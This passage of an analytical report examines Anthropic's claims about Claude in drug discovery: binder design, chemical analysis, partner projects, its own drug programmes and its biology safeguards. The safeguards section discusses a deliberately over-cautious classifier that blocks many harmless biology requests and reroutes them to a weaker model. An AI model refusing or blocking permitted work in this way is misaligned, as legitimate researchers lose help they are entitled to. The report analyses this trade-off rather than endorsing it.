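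The entrants included amateurs as well as experts, and their budgets varied. Claude also had an advantage over them because its reading list included the reports or results of four of the six competitions, including RBX1. Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". Shanehsazzadeh is more careful and doesn't claim that Claude's designs beat what an expert would get with the same tools and budget, because Anthropic didn't run that comparison.

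A hackathon on TREM2 compared AI agents with human designers more directly. thenote.app's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context* reports that six AI agents, one of them running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 12 binders from 35 designs (34%), while human designers produced 25 from 65 (38%). The article is a weak source, though Shanehsazzadeh cites the same event. The rates are too close to show that either group was better.

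Most of the 15 targets are also well-studied benchmarks. 98% of Claude's designs had no close match in the main public archive of protein structures, so it wasn't simply copying known binders. But it did rely on knowing where a binder should attach. For ten targets, scientists had already identified the site where a natural partner binds, and on eight of those, at least 91% of Claude's designs targeted that site. A company working on a new target may not have that information. Anthropic included 15-PGDH and GDF-8 as less familiar cases. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 25% on 15-PGDH and latent GDF-8 together, against 36.7% on the other 13 targets. A lower hit rate on less familiar targets is what one would expect, but two targets are too few to establish a pattern.

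Cost is another limit. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) that its budget of up to $10,000 per target was more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford. An internal Claude model has since made more than 30 of the publicly available programs about four times faster on average. If a whole session sped up by the same factor, the same work would cost roughly $2,500.

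Even the best of these proteins is a long way from being a medicine. The laboratories tested only binding, and nobody has checked experimentally whether the designs fold as predicted. Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders are not a standard type of drug. Adaptyv notes that they would first need a form that companies can manufacture and store, and then the usual preclinical tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that Anthropic was reporting on its own models. But Anthropic has released the prompts, designs and measurements, so other laboratories can repeat the work.

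### The chemical analysis test

The second experiment used Claude Opus 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model for such work. After making a compound, chemists have to confirm that it's the one they intended and measure its purity. They usually use two instruments. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) produces a series of peaks whose positions and sizes show what the molecule's hydrogen atoms are attached to and how many there are. Liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) separates a sample into its components, then measures how much of each is present and how heavy its molecules are.

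Anthropic gave Claude short plain-language instructions and the raw files for one routine sample from a contract laboratory. Claude processed the NMR file in 23 minutes and the LC-MS file in 19, working on both at once. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%, and its hydrogen count for each peak was within 0.08 of the laboratory's.

The LC-MS file was in an undocumented format meant for the manufacturer's own software. Claude worked out the encoding and checked it by reproducing the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. In the NMR data, it marked four broad peaks as hydrogens probably attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and suggested adding heavy water to the sample, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had independently run the same test. When Claude received the results, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then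 noticed that only two had.

According to the laboratory's records, the chemist spent about two minutes of hands-on time processing each NMR spectrum. Claude took more than ten times as long on that step, which makes its speed less impressive. The laboratory's LC-MS report came about two hours after the sample went into the instrument. Its finished report on the compound arrived four days after the first spectrum, whereas Claude wrote its report within 25 minutes. Most of those four days must have been waiting, because the staff analyse compounds one at a time and have other work to do.

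A drug company could mainly save waiting time, along with some of its chemists' attention. Anthropic says that a full analysis typically takes a chemist half an hour to an hour per sample. For 100 compounds, that would be 50 to 100 hours of work, while the NMR processing alone, at two minutes per spectrum, would take just over three hours. A shorter wait helps most when a chemist can't choose the next compound to make until the last result is in. If the team has plenty of other compounds to work on, a four-day delay may matter very little.

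One sample is also too few to estimate how often Claude gets such an analysis wrong. Errors like its mistake about the four peaks could lead a chemist to misidentify a compound, so a company would want to know how many of them Claude fails to catch.

### Results for newer models

Anthropic had made broader claims about drug design when it launched Mythos 5 in June, before the August experiments. It said that its protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of the process "by around 10 times" and that nine of 14 targets had yielded strong drug design candidates. It published no binding measurements with that announcement and didn't say which parts of the process had become faster.

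The results for Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* come from tests by two outside organisations. The model's hit rate was nearly 50% across 12 targets, the highest Anthropic had measured. On EGFR, Nipah glycoprotein G and 15-PGDH, its best designs bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in Adaptyv's competitions. According to a footnote, the Nipah comparison includes only competition entries aimed at the same part of the protein as Claude's designs. One entry aimed at the stalk instead had a KD of about 1.4 nM, comparable to Claude's best.

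Some of the rise from 35% to nearly 50% could come from the choice of targets. Without TNFα, BBF-14 and maltose-binding protein, the hit rate in Mythos Preview's single-target results in August would have been 44% on the remaining 12 targets. The improvement in affinity is better evidence of progress, particularly on 15-PGDH, where Mythos Preview had produced only one binder.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newest model scored 85.1% on a 24-hour binder design benchmark, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. These scores are probably not laboratory hit rates, since Mythos 5.1's laboratory hit rate was nearly 50%. Most scientists can't use the strongest models for this work, because Anthropic limits the models' biological abilities to vetted users to prevent misuse.

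### Outside evaluations of AI agents in biology

*Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026), a Duke University study conducted without Anthropic's involvement, tested AI agents on 76 tasks involving antibodies, enzymes, binders and other proteins. On the Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench* leaderboard, a human expert scores 61.2 and the best agent, which runs on DeepSeek V3, scores 60.4. The agents used evaluation tools only 14% as intensively as the expert did, and extra guidance didn't close that gap. Anthropic's long prompt may have helped with this weakness, because it prescribed how Claude had to score its candidates before choosing among them.

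Other evaluations test data analysis, which is most of what Anthropic's life sciences customers can use Claude for today. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could reproduce the results of 20 published biology studies from their raw data and methods. The team works at Edison Scientific, which builds AI tools for research. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol did best, reproducing 48% of the requested results closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46%. Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it put some results in the wrong format.

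The models did much worse on large datasets, averaging 10% when the raw data exceeded 100 gigabytes. They also struggled with results that depended on three or more successive analyses, where an early mistake can spoil the later steps. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, which is cheap compared with a scientist's time, but only about half of the results are right and someone still has to check which ones. The benchmark also prescribes the method for every analysis, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one.

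Earlier tests found similar problems in shorter jobs. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 394 problems in single-cell gene activity, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 53%. Accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points on data from less-documented laboratory equipment. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), agents completed most standard analyses, but they chose files carelessly, did little to check their inputs and were easily distracted by irrelevant material.

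These scores go out of date quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of computer-based research tasks, Anthropic reports 24.7% for Fable 5, 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, all released since June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1%. The models that Koch and colleagues tested in August are already well behind these, and the newest models would probably do better on many of the same tasks.

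Image analysis may improve more slowly. *BIABench* (2026) consists of 16 tasks from published studies that relied on microscope images, a common source of data in drug research. Agents handled routine two-dimensional images well, but no agent scored above 0.19 on some tasks with three-dimensional images or time-lapse sequences. Neither stronger models nor detailed expert instructions eliminated this difference.

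## Partner projects and Anthropic's own drug programmes

Anthropic's progress report of 27 October 2026 covers real drug programmes, whereas its August tests mostly used well-studied benchmark targets and involved minibinders, which aren't a standard type of drug. Over several months, Anthropic worked with five drug companies and an investment firm, and it also began developing its own drugs.

Anthropic had three aims, according to 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the report. It wanted to learn where its models are strong and weak across the tasks of drug development, and to give the industry examples to follow. It also hopes the research itself will lead to new medicines for food allergies, rare childhood diseases and some cancers. Anthropic says it now has a ranked list of improvements to make to its models, but it hasn't disclosed what is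 on it.

The table shows how much evidence supports each partner's result. Only Enveda's test directly compared people working with Claude to people working without it.

| Partner | Claude's task | Size of the test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Column Group | Judging drug targets | 45 pairs of a target and a disease | None given |
| Generate Biomedicines | Shortening a genetic component of a cancer therapy | Results given for one design | The standard component |
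| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies for food allergy | About 35,000 designs; number tested in the laboratory not given | An existing drug, for one of two functions |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving two antibody fragments | About 1,010 variants | The original fragments |
| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents | Four records, 1,061 pages | Human reviewers |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Assessing trial plans | None given | An executive's estimate of staff time |

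### The Column Group: judging targets

The Column Group, which invests in drug companies, is setting up a company called Pleiades, in which a small staff would use Claude to run many drug programmes at once. Drug research is slow, expensive and likely to fail, so investors tend to prefer ideas with a record of success. The Column Group wants to find out whether investors would fund riskier ideas if research were cheaper and faster.

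Pleiades started with target selection, where a mistake may not become apparent until phase 2. Its first tool is a Claude skill that assesses whether a target is worth pursuing for a given disease, and the company has tried it on 45 target–disease pairs. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, published on a Chinese financial news site, reports how many of the assessments were correct or how Pleiades judged correctness.

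Such a tool is hard to test fairly. If the pairs come from past drug programmes, Claude's training data may already include which ones failed, while the outcomes of current programmes won't be known for years. The sample of 45 pairs is also small. If the tool had judged 36 of them correctly (80%), its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 66% and 89%.

### Generate Biomedicines: a shorter component for a cancer therapy

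Generate Biomedicines wants to extend CAR-T therapy, which works against some blood cancers, to solid tumours. In this treatment, doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient, a laboratory adds genetic instructions for a receptor that recognises the cancer, and doctors return the cells to the patient. Generate is trying to shorten one section of the instructions to make room for others suited to solid tumours.

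Six of Generate's scientists used Claude Code to design new versions of that section. One was about 70% shorter than the standard version. In laboratory tests, T cells that carried it made roughly ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer.

The summary line of Udinmwen's *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026) credits the design with a tenfold boost in "cell activity". That overstates the result, because the tenfold increase was in the number of receptors. A cell with ten times as many receptors doesn't necessarily kill ten times as many tumour cells, and a high number can exhaust T cells by keeping them switched on. The finding that these cells stayed active for longer is reassuring about exhaustion.

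The press accounts don't give a figure for the improvement in killing or the number of other designs the scientists tried. The tests were also on cells in a laboratory, whereas in a patient, T cells have trouble entering a solid tumour, and the tissue inside it suppresses them. A shorter set of instructions might leave room for genes that help with those problems, but Generate would have to add the genes and test the result.

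### Divergence Labs: antibodies for food allergy

Divergence Labs is developing a food allergy treatment that targets immunoglobulin E (IgE), an antibody that sits on certain immune cells. When IgE meets a food the person is allergic to, those cells release chemicals that cause hives, swelling or, at worst, a life-threatening reaction. An existing drug, Xolair, mainly binds IgE in the bloodstream before it can attach to the cells, as Bloom explains in *AI Designs 35,000 Antibodies in Weeks* (2026). Divergence also wants to remove IgE that is already attached. Its drug would be a single antibody with one part that binds IgE tightly and another that pulls it off the cell.

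Claude turned this goal into a detailed design plan and produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, with little human involvement. In the first laboratory screens, researchers found three designs that bind IgE and 20 that dislodge it. Three of the 20 appeared to dislodge more IgE than the standard medication did, according to webindia123's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment* (2026).

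The figure of 35,000 that made the headlines is the number of designs Claude produced. Calculating a hit rate would require the number that the laboratory tested. If it tested all of them, the 23 successes would be about one in 1,500, but if it tested only a few hundred, the rate would be many times higher.

The comparison with the standard medication may also be easy to win. If that medication is Xolair, Claude's designs beat it at something other than its main function. The three designs would have to do well on a harder measure, such as preventing a reaction to peanuts, before anyone could call them better drugs.

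Divergence's next step is to combine the two parts in one molecule. Each part may work less well once it is attached to the other. The company will also have to show that the drug doesn't set off allergic reactions, which it is meant to prevent. Immune cells start these reactions when something links neighbouring IgE molecules on their surface, and an antibody that binds IgE while it is still on the cell could do that.

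### BigHat Biosciences: improving existing molecules

BigHat started with two working antibody fragments, one that targets cancer cells and one that keeps a drug in the body for longer. The company wanted both fragments to bind more tightly, withstand more heat and clump together less. This is the slow stage described earlier, in which chemists make many variants of a hit to correct its faults.

BigHat connected Claude to the system that holds its experimental data. Claude proposed changes to the fragments, and BigHat's automated laboratory made and tested about 1,010 variants in around ten weeks. The best variants bound more than ten times as tightly as the original molecules. The cancer-targeting fragment withstood temperatures 18°C higher than before, and the other clumped more than 100 times more slowly.

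Partway through the work, a standard measure of stability began to look misleading. Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and proposed a different measure and changes to the test procedure. This may be more useful to a drug company than another set of variants, since a team can waste months optimising its molecules for the wrong measure. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Claude or a scientist first noticed the problem.

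The improvements are large, but BigHat compared the variants only with the original molecules. It was combining AI with an automated laboratory before this project, and its own methods might have produced similar improvements in the same ten weeks. To measure what Claude added, BigHat would need to run two campaigns on the same fragment, one with Claude and one without. It would also help to know whether any single variant had all the improvements. Changes that strengthen binding often make a molecule less stable, so the best binder and the most stable variant could easily be different molecules.

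### Enveda: manufacturing records and regulatory documents

Before a company can give a drug to trial participants, it has to document that each batch met strict quality standards. At Enveda, manufacturing chemists were spending up to 75% of their time on paperwork. The company built a system in which Claude has access to all of Enveda's manufacturing documents and flags possible problems for a person to check.

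Enveda tested the system on four manufacturing records totalling 1,061 pages. Claude flagged all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, along with seven they had missed. Review time, including the human check of Claude's work, fell 89%, from 25.9 hours to 2.8 hours, according to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site.

This is the best-documented comparison of the six. It also shows that human review is an imperfect standard, because the reviewers found only 11 of the 18 known problems. But there are reasons not to expect the same result everywhere:

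- Eleven problems are too few to establish how reliably Claude catches them. If it normally caught only 76%, it would still find all 11 about one time in 20.
- According to 字母榜, the seven extra problems came from one run of the system. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so another run might flag fewer.
- The press accounts don't say how many of Claude's flags were false alarms. Staff have to check those too, although the 2.8 hours should already include that work.

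The speed of the new process also carries a risk. A reviewer who covers 1,061 pages in 2.8 hours has less than ten seconds per page, compared with almost a minute and a half before. At that pace, people can only be checking what Claude has flagged, and they would probably not notice a problem it had missed. Enveda could measure how often Claude misses problems by having someone read in full a random sample of the pages it did not flag.

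Claude also wrote first drafts of two important regulatory documents. It finished one in four hours, while people normally take about three months. In the other, Enveda's usual human review found one minor error. Each result comes from a single document, and the two times aren't directly comparable because the three months may include meetings, waiting for data and approval by managers. Documents of this kind can delay the start of a trial, and in that case a faster draft would let the trial start sooner, but if the company is still waiting for the results of animal safety tests, it saves only labour.

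### Bristol Myers Squibb: predicting whether trials will succeed

Bristol Myers Squibb is the newest partner and the only large drugmaker among the six. It is using Claude to look for bottlenecks in clinical trial planning. Claude analyses the company's own data on drugs in early human trials, evaluates the trial plans and estimates each study's chance of success.

Michael Pourdehnad, who leads the company's early clinical development in blood cancers, other cancers and cell therapy, said that Claude produced a solid first analysis from a single prompt and helped his team compare options for developing a drug, work that would otherwise have taken days. Neither company has given a figure for how accurate the predictions are. One headline on Udinmwen's article describes a "Big Pharma giant" relying on Claude to predict whether trials will succeed, which goes well beyond what Pourdehnad described.

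Accuracy would be a poor measure in any case, because most drugs fail. At the 8% success rate that Novartis's chief executive gives for the industry, a model that predicted failure every time would be right 92% of the time but useless. A useful model would separate the better candidates from the worse ones. If the third of drugs it rated highest succeeded 16% of the time and the rest 4% of the time, it would be valuable to a company deciding which trials to pay for. But the company would need the outcomes of about 200 drugs to have a good chance of confirming that difference, and collecting that many on its own would take many years.

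Past trials would give a faster answer, but as with Pleiades' targets, Claude may have read about the results. The two companies plan to expand the project in 2027 and to study whether AI can raise the success rate of early development.

### The decision to develop drugs for neglected diseases

Anthropic announced its own drug programmes in June 2026, at the launch event for Claude Science. It said it would concentrate on early, preclinical work and look for treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees the programmes as part of its mission and expects first-hand experience of drug development to help it build better models and tools for the rest of the industry. Anthropic also offered grants for research on rare diseases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

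Rare diseases are unattractive to drug companies because development costs don't fall in proportion to the number of patients. A company still has to complete every stage, but has only a few hundred or a few thousand possible buyers. If Claude could make the preclinical work much cheaper, some of these programmes might become worthwhile. Human trials would still be expensive, though they are usually smaller for rare diseases.

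Anthropic's biology work has also expanded beyond computer evaluations to physical experiments in a wet lab, as Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September. The lab is in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026), which cites the Reuters story.

An AI company has good reason to want its own laboratory. In August, Anthropic waited nearly three weeks for one of its outside laboratories to measure Claude's proteins, and many questions in biology have no agreed answer that a model could learn from published papers. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* says the company is betting on a combination of general AI models, feedback from its own experiments and staff who know how biotech companies operate.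 SynBioBeta is optimistic about protein and antibody design, but considers work on harder problems, such as understanding what causes a disease and choosing the right patients for a drug, to be at an early stage.

On 27 August, Anthropic also released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which lets Claude coordinate and operate laboratory instruments. 字母榜 reports that researchers at the drug company Genentech used it to connect an automatic pipette, a robotic arm and a measuring instrument, and to automate a test of protein concentration. That measurement is routine, so the demonstration tested whether Claude could control the machines rather than whether it could make discoveries.

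The laboratory hasn't replaced outside contractors, who also tested the scorpion-toxin binders that Anthropic published in October. Anthropic had developed the prompt and four follow-ups for that project with Citrini Research, an investment research firm.

### The gene-editing lead

In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors about a molecular machine that might become a gene-editing tool. This is probably the enzyme system with "CRISPR-like repeats" that the company announced on 23 September. Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the company said AI agents at its biology laboratory had found a strange DNA pattern in viral genomes, and that the announcement started a dispute.

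CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria. The bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences, and an enzyme uses copies of those pieces to find and cut the matching virus. Scientists turned this into an editing tool by giving the enzyme a guide they chose. A newly discovered system with similar repeats might therefore yield another editing tool, but the repeats alone don't prove that it can be programmed. Researchers would have to show that it cuts or changes DNA at a chosen place, works in human cells and rarely alters the wrong place.

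Turning a discovery like this into a medicine can take decades. Japanese scientists first described the CRISPR repeats in 1987, other researchers showed in 2012 that they could programme the associated enzyme to cut chosen DNA, and regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in late 2023. Scientists now know much more about such systems and would move faster, but a lead of this kind is at a much earlier stage than a drug candidate with results in animals.

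### Mithril Medicine

Anthropic's most advanced drug programme came from Mithril Medicine, a company it bought in July 2026. Mithril had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, and was working on treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that weaken the muscles. Anthropic announced the purchase in October without disclosing the price.

Tranbarger had worked in biotech finance at Goldman Sachs, at an investment firm and at the gene-editing company Prime Medicine, and sat on the board of a rare-disease charity. He founded Mithril in 2025 with help from Atlas Venture, which invests in biotech start-ups. Part-time scientific advisers supported him, and 11 outside laboratories ran the experiments, according to 字母榜.

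Claude did much of the work that normally requires an operations team. It organised contracts with the laboratories, tracked the progress of each project, arranged logistics and handovers, drafted emails, put experimental data in order and helped plan the next experiments. Tranbarger set the direction, judged the results and managed the relationships with the laboratories. He calls this way of working a "Pipeline-in-a-Person". For one of the two diseases, the project went from the idea to a promising result in mice in less than 18 months.

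Neither Anthropic nor the press accounts compare the 18 months with the time a similar company would have needed without Claude. Mithril is also a single case, with an experienced founder and a well-connected investor. It is a "one-person company" only in its payroll, since people at 11 contracted laboratories also did the work. Still, coordinating that many contractors is demanding, and it's plausible that Claude allowed Tranbarger to put off hiring several people.

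#### The treatment and the mouse experiment

The programme concerns LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy. Children with this disease lack laminin-α2, a protein that supports the membrane around each muscle fibre. Their muscles produce extra laminin-α4, a related protein, but it can't perform the same function. No existing treatment changes the course of the disease.

Mithril designed an antibody to make the substitute protein useful. One end binds laminin-α4 and the other binds a molecule on the surface of the muscle cell, linking the two and restoring a connection that the missing protein would normally provide. A standard antibody drug blocks its target, so this use is unusual. The approach also avoids having to deliver a replacement gene to muscles throughout the body.

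In a preliminary experiment, researchers gave the antibody to mice that lack laminin-α2. Mice that received one version of it had about twice the maximum muscle force and grip strength of mice that received a liquid without the drug. Four of eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group, according to 字母榜.

The difference in deaths is encouraging but could be due to chance. If the high-dose group also had eight mice, a gap at least that large would appear about 28% of the time even if the antibody had no effect on survival. The doubling in strength is more persuasive, because grip strength and muscle force were measured separately and both increased.

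#### What a mouse result can show

The experiment suggests that the bridge works in a living animal, which the computer tests and binding measurements described earlier cannot show. The antibody apparently reached the muscles, attached where it was supposed to and made them stronger. Mice are also a better model for this disease than for many others, because the disease is caused by a single missing protein and the mice lack the same one. In Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, scientists still argue about the cause, and the animals they use reproduce only part of the illness.

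But the experiment can't show that the antibody is safe for children or what dose they would need. A child is hundreds of times heavier than a mouse, would probably need treatment for years and might develop an immune reaction to the antibody. Doctors often diagnose the disease after the muscles are damaged, and a new connection between cell and membrane may not repair old scars. The treatment also depends on laminin-α4, and the amount in a patient's muscles could differ from the amount in the mice.

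Larger animal experiments, safety tests and a reliable manufacturing process come next. Anthropic says human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest if the candidate remains effective. That would be roughly three to four years after Mithril's founding, near the fast end of the range in the old industry chart, which is three and a half to six and a half years for work before human trials. Claude may have helped Tranbarger reach the mouse result quickly, but the remaining preclinical work will take longer than the work he has finished.

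Tranbarger has joined Anthropic, where he is continuing both programmes and plans to start several more.

### The objection that Anthropic competes with its customers

Anthropic now sells software to drug companies and develops its own drugs. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that Anthropic could become a competitive threat to drugmakers, which may worry about a technology company creating and selling medicines. EMARKETER adds that it is far too early for sweeping conclusions.

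A drugmaker could worry that Anthropic will bring out a rival medicine or, even if Anthropic never sells a drug, that it will use the drugmaker's information to guide its own research. Enveda gave Claude access to its manufacturing documents, BigHat connected Claude to its experimental data, and Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse proprietary data on drugs in trials. Customers who share this much want to be sure that Anthropic won't use what they reveal about their targets and failures. Contracts and technical barriers can reduce that risk, but a supplier with no drug programmes wouldn't have the same incentive to use the information.

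Anthropic's main reply is that it chooses diseases that drugmakers neglect. Its executives told the health news site STAT that it may focus on therapies outside the industry's core interests, EMARKETER reports. The Mithril programmes fit that description, and a drugmaker with no muscular dystrophy research loses nothing if they succeed. But the executives' statement isn't a commitment, and the industry's core interests can change. Rare-disease drugs can command very high prices, and some large companies have built profitable businesses on them. A method that works for one muscle disease may also be useful for a common disease.

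The partner projects fit this reply less well. Food allergy and cancer are large markets in which drugmakers compete intensely. Xolair is a product of Genentech and Novartis, and Genentech helped Anthropic demonstrate its laboratory equipment standard. If Divergence's antibody works, Anthropic will have helped create a competitor to Xolair. Any supplier that serves a whole industry, such as a maker of laboratory instruments, helps its customers compete with one another. But Anthropic's scientists also take part in the research, and the company lists new drugs among the projects' aims.

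Anthropic also said in June that its programmes would focus on the preclinical stage. Staying out of human trials would leave the most expensive part of the business to drug companies, which could then buy Anthropic's drug candidates instead of competing with it. This limit is less clear in the October report. Anthropic gives a possible start date for trials of its muscular dystrophy drug, and it plans to expand Claude's role in clinical trials as its programmes advance and as it finds partners with drugs at that stage. It could do both without running a trial itself, because another company could take over the drug and Claude could work on trials that other companies run.

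The third reply is that Anthropic needs its own programmes to learn what its tools lack. Anthropic says the bottlenecks are scattered across the whole process and that the best way to find them is to get deeply involved in real drug programmes. This argument has some merit, since a company that has to coordinate 11 laboratories and prepare a drug for human trials will notice problems that don't appear in a benchmark. But the six partnerships already give Anthropic that kind of experience. Its own programmes also let it fail, change direction and publish the details, which a partner with a patent to protect might not allow.

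How seriously customers take the objection will depend largely on who owns and sells the drugs. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced whether it will license its candidates to drug companies, sell them, give them to a nonprofit or pay for human trials itself. Licensing or selling them would give drugmakers a new source of candidates, while taking them to market would make Anthropic a drug company. Anthropic will probably have to decide first for the Mithril antibody, because somebody has to pay for its trials and take legal responsibility for them before the first patient receives a dose.

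## Why Anthropic restricts biological research in its strongest models

Anthropic keeps most drug companies from using its strongest models for professional biology, the work they would most like help with, because much of the knowledge used to design medicines could also help someone make a biological weapon. It blocks this work in the Fable models, which anyone can buy, and allows it in the Mythos models, which only vetted organisations can use. Everyone else has to use an Opus model for it.

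### Why medical research can look dangerous

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of the overlap between ordinary and dangerous research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either job could look alarming out of context, and a malicious user could just as easily claim that dangerous work is ordinary research.

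Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious users abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. The company also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which concludes that several governments probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

The evidence about the models comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests. For Mythos 5.1, experts tried to get harmful help from the model, and biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists to test whether it could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, so it kept the same safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion, because publishing the tests in full might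 help someone misuse the models. An AI company also has some interest in describing its product as powerful, though here Anthropic is giving up sales because of its own warning.

### What happens to a blocked request

When a customer sends Fable a request, a smaller AI system called a classifier checks whether it falls into a restricted area of biology. The classifier also checks Fable's output for harmful material. If it finds a problem, the software passes the request to Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The customer can see when this happens and usually still gets an answer.

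The restricted areas include virology, toxicology and molecular design. The last two are central to drug development, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

Opus has biological safeguards too, since Anthropic offers vetted users a version with looser ones. Some requests may therefore get no useful answer from either model.

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifier too cautious, so it stops some requests that are very probably harmless. Even an accurate classifier would stop many harmless requests. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop about ten malicious ones and 10,000 harmless ones. These rates are invented, but any test for something very rare has the same problem.

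Fallbacks can also make research harder to repeat. In a long analysis, Fable might do most of the steps and Opus the rest. A colleague who runs the same analysis after Anthropic has revised the classifier might get a different mix of the two models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) recommends that researchers record the exact model, the time and every fallback. Drug companies especially need these records because regulators may ask how they produced a result.

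### Changes between June and December 2026

Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery when it launched the model in June, but blocked almost all biology questions. AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that the company was rerouting questions about biology and chemistry, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic has since said it expected the frustration. It could have waited for a more precise classifier, but that would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

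On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a classifier retrained on more detailed rules, after asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported the change under a headline about Anthropic reopening biology on its top model. That was true for patients who wanted to understand a lab result, students and many doctors, but a chemist designing a drug would have noticed little difference because molecular design was still blocked.

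On 18 August, when it published Claude's protein design results, Anthropic confirmed that life science research was blocked in its most capable model and that protein design was unavailable in Fable 5. It also said that an access programme for scientists was one of its highest priorities, and by 27 August it had enrolled the first participants. Fable 5.1, released shortly afterwards, still sent life science research and development requests to Opus.

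| Model | Who can use it | Professional biology |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Any customer | Available, within Opus's own safeguards |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Any customer | Passed to Opus |
| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Available, under looser safeguards |

Anthropic seems to have kept this division for its newest models. It describes Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for life sciences research and offers it only to vetted organisations, a restriction that would make little sense if Fable 5.2 gave everyone the same abilities. It is less clear whether Fable 5.2 blocks fewer harmless questions than Fable 5.1 did. The main change by December was therefore that some professionals could get around the block, which probably remained in place for everyone else.

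### Who qualifies for trusted access

Life science professionals apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Approved users get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, so the vetting changes only what users may ask it to do. All safeguards unrelated to biology still apply.

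When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it didn't list the criteria for vetting. Access was limited to a set of US organisations, and the company said it was working with the government to admit more, both at home and abroad. The limit matters because many large drug companies are European. Sanofi and Novo Nordisk, which both endorse Claude on Anthropic's website, are based in France and Denmark.

Government policy can also interrupt access. After the United States lifted export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations. A drugmaker that builds its research around a Mythos model needs a plan in case it loses access at short notice.

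CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Professional credentials therefore can't be the only test for admission to the programme, which presumably also has to consider what applicants intend to do and how well they control access to their work.

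### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people could misuse AI to design biological weapons. In a passage Turner reproduces, the company says it has "strict guardrails and trusted access programs" meant to block misuse while allowing beneficial work.

The prospectus also discusses externalities, the effects of a product on people who neither buy nor sell it. According to the prospectus, a company that tries to encourage the good effects of AI and prevent the bad ones works partly against "the natural incentives of a for-profit company". The biology restrictions are a clear example. If Anthropic allowed drug design in Fable, it would earn more revenue, but much of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people who were never its customers. Turner thinks Anthropic is asking investors in the prospectus to believe that ordinary commercial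 incentives are almost certainly inadequate to manage the consequences of AI.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that's right, shareholders may be surprised when a safeguard reduces sales. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors legal freedom to accept such losses but doesn't oblige them to keep any particular restriction.

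### The dispute over the limits

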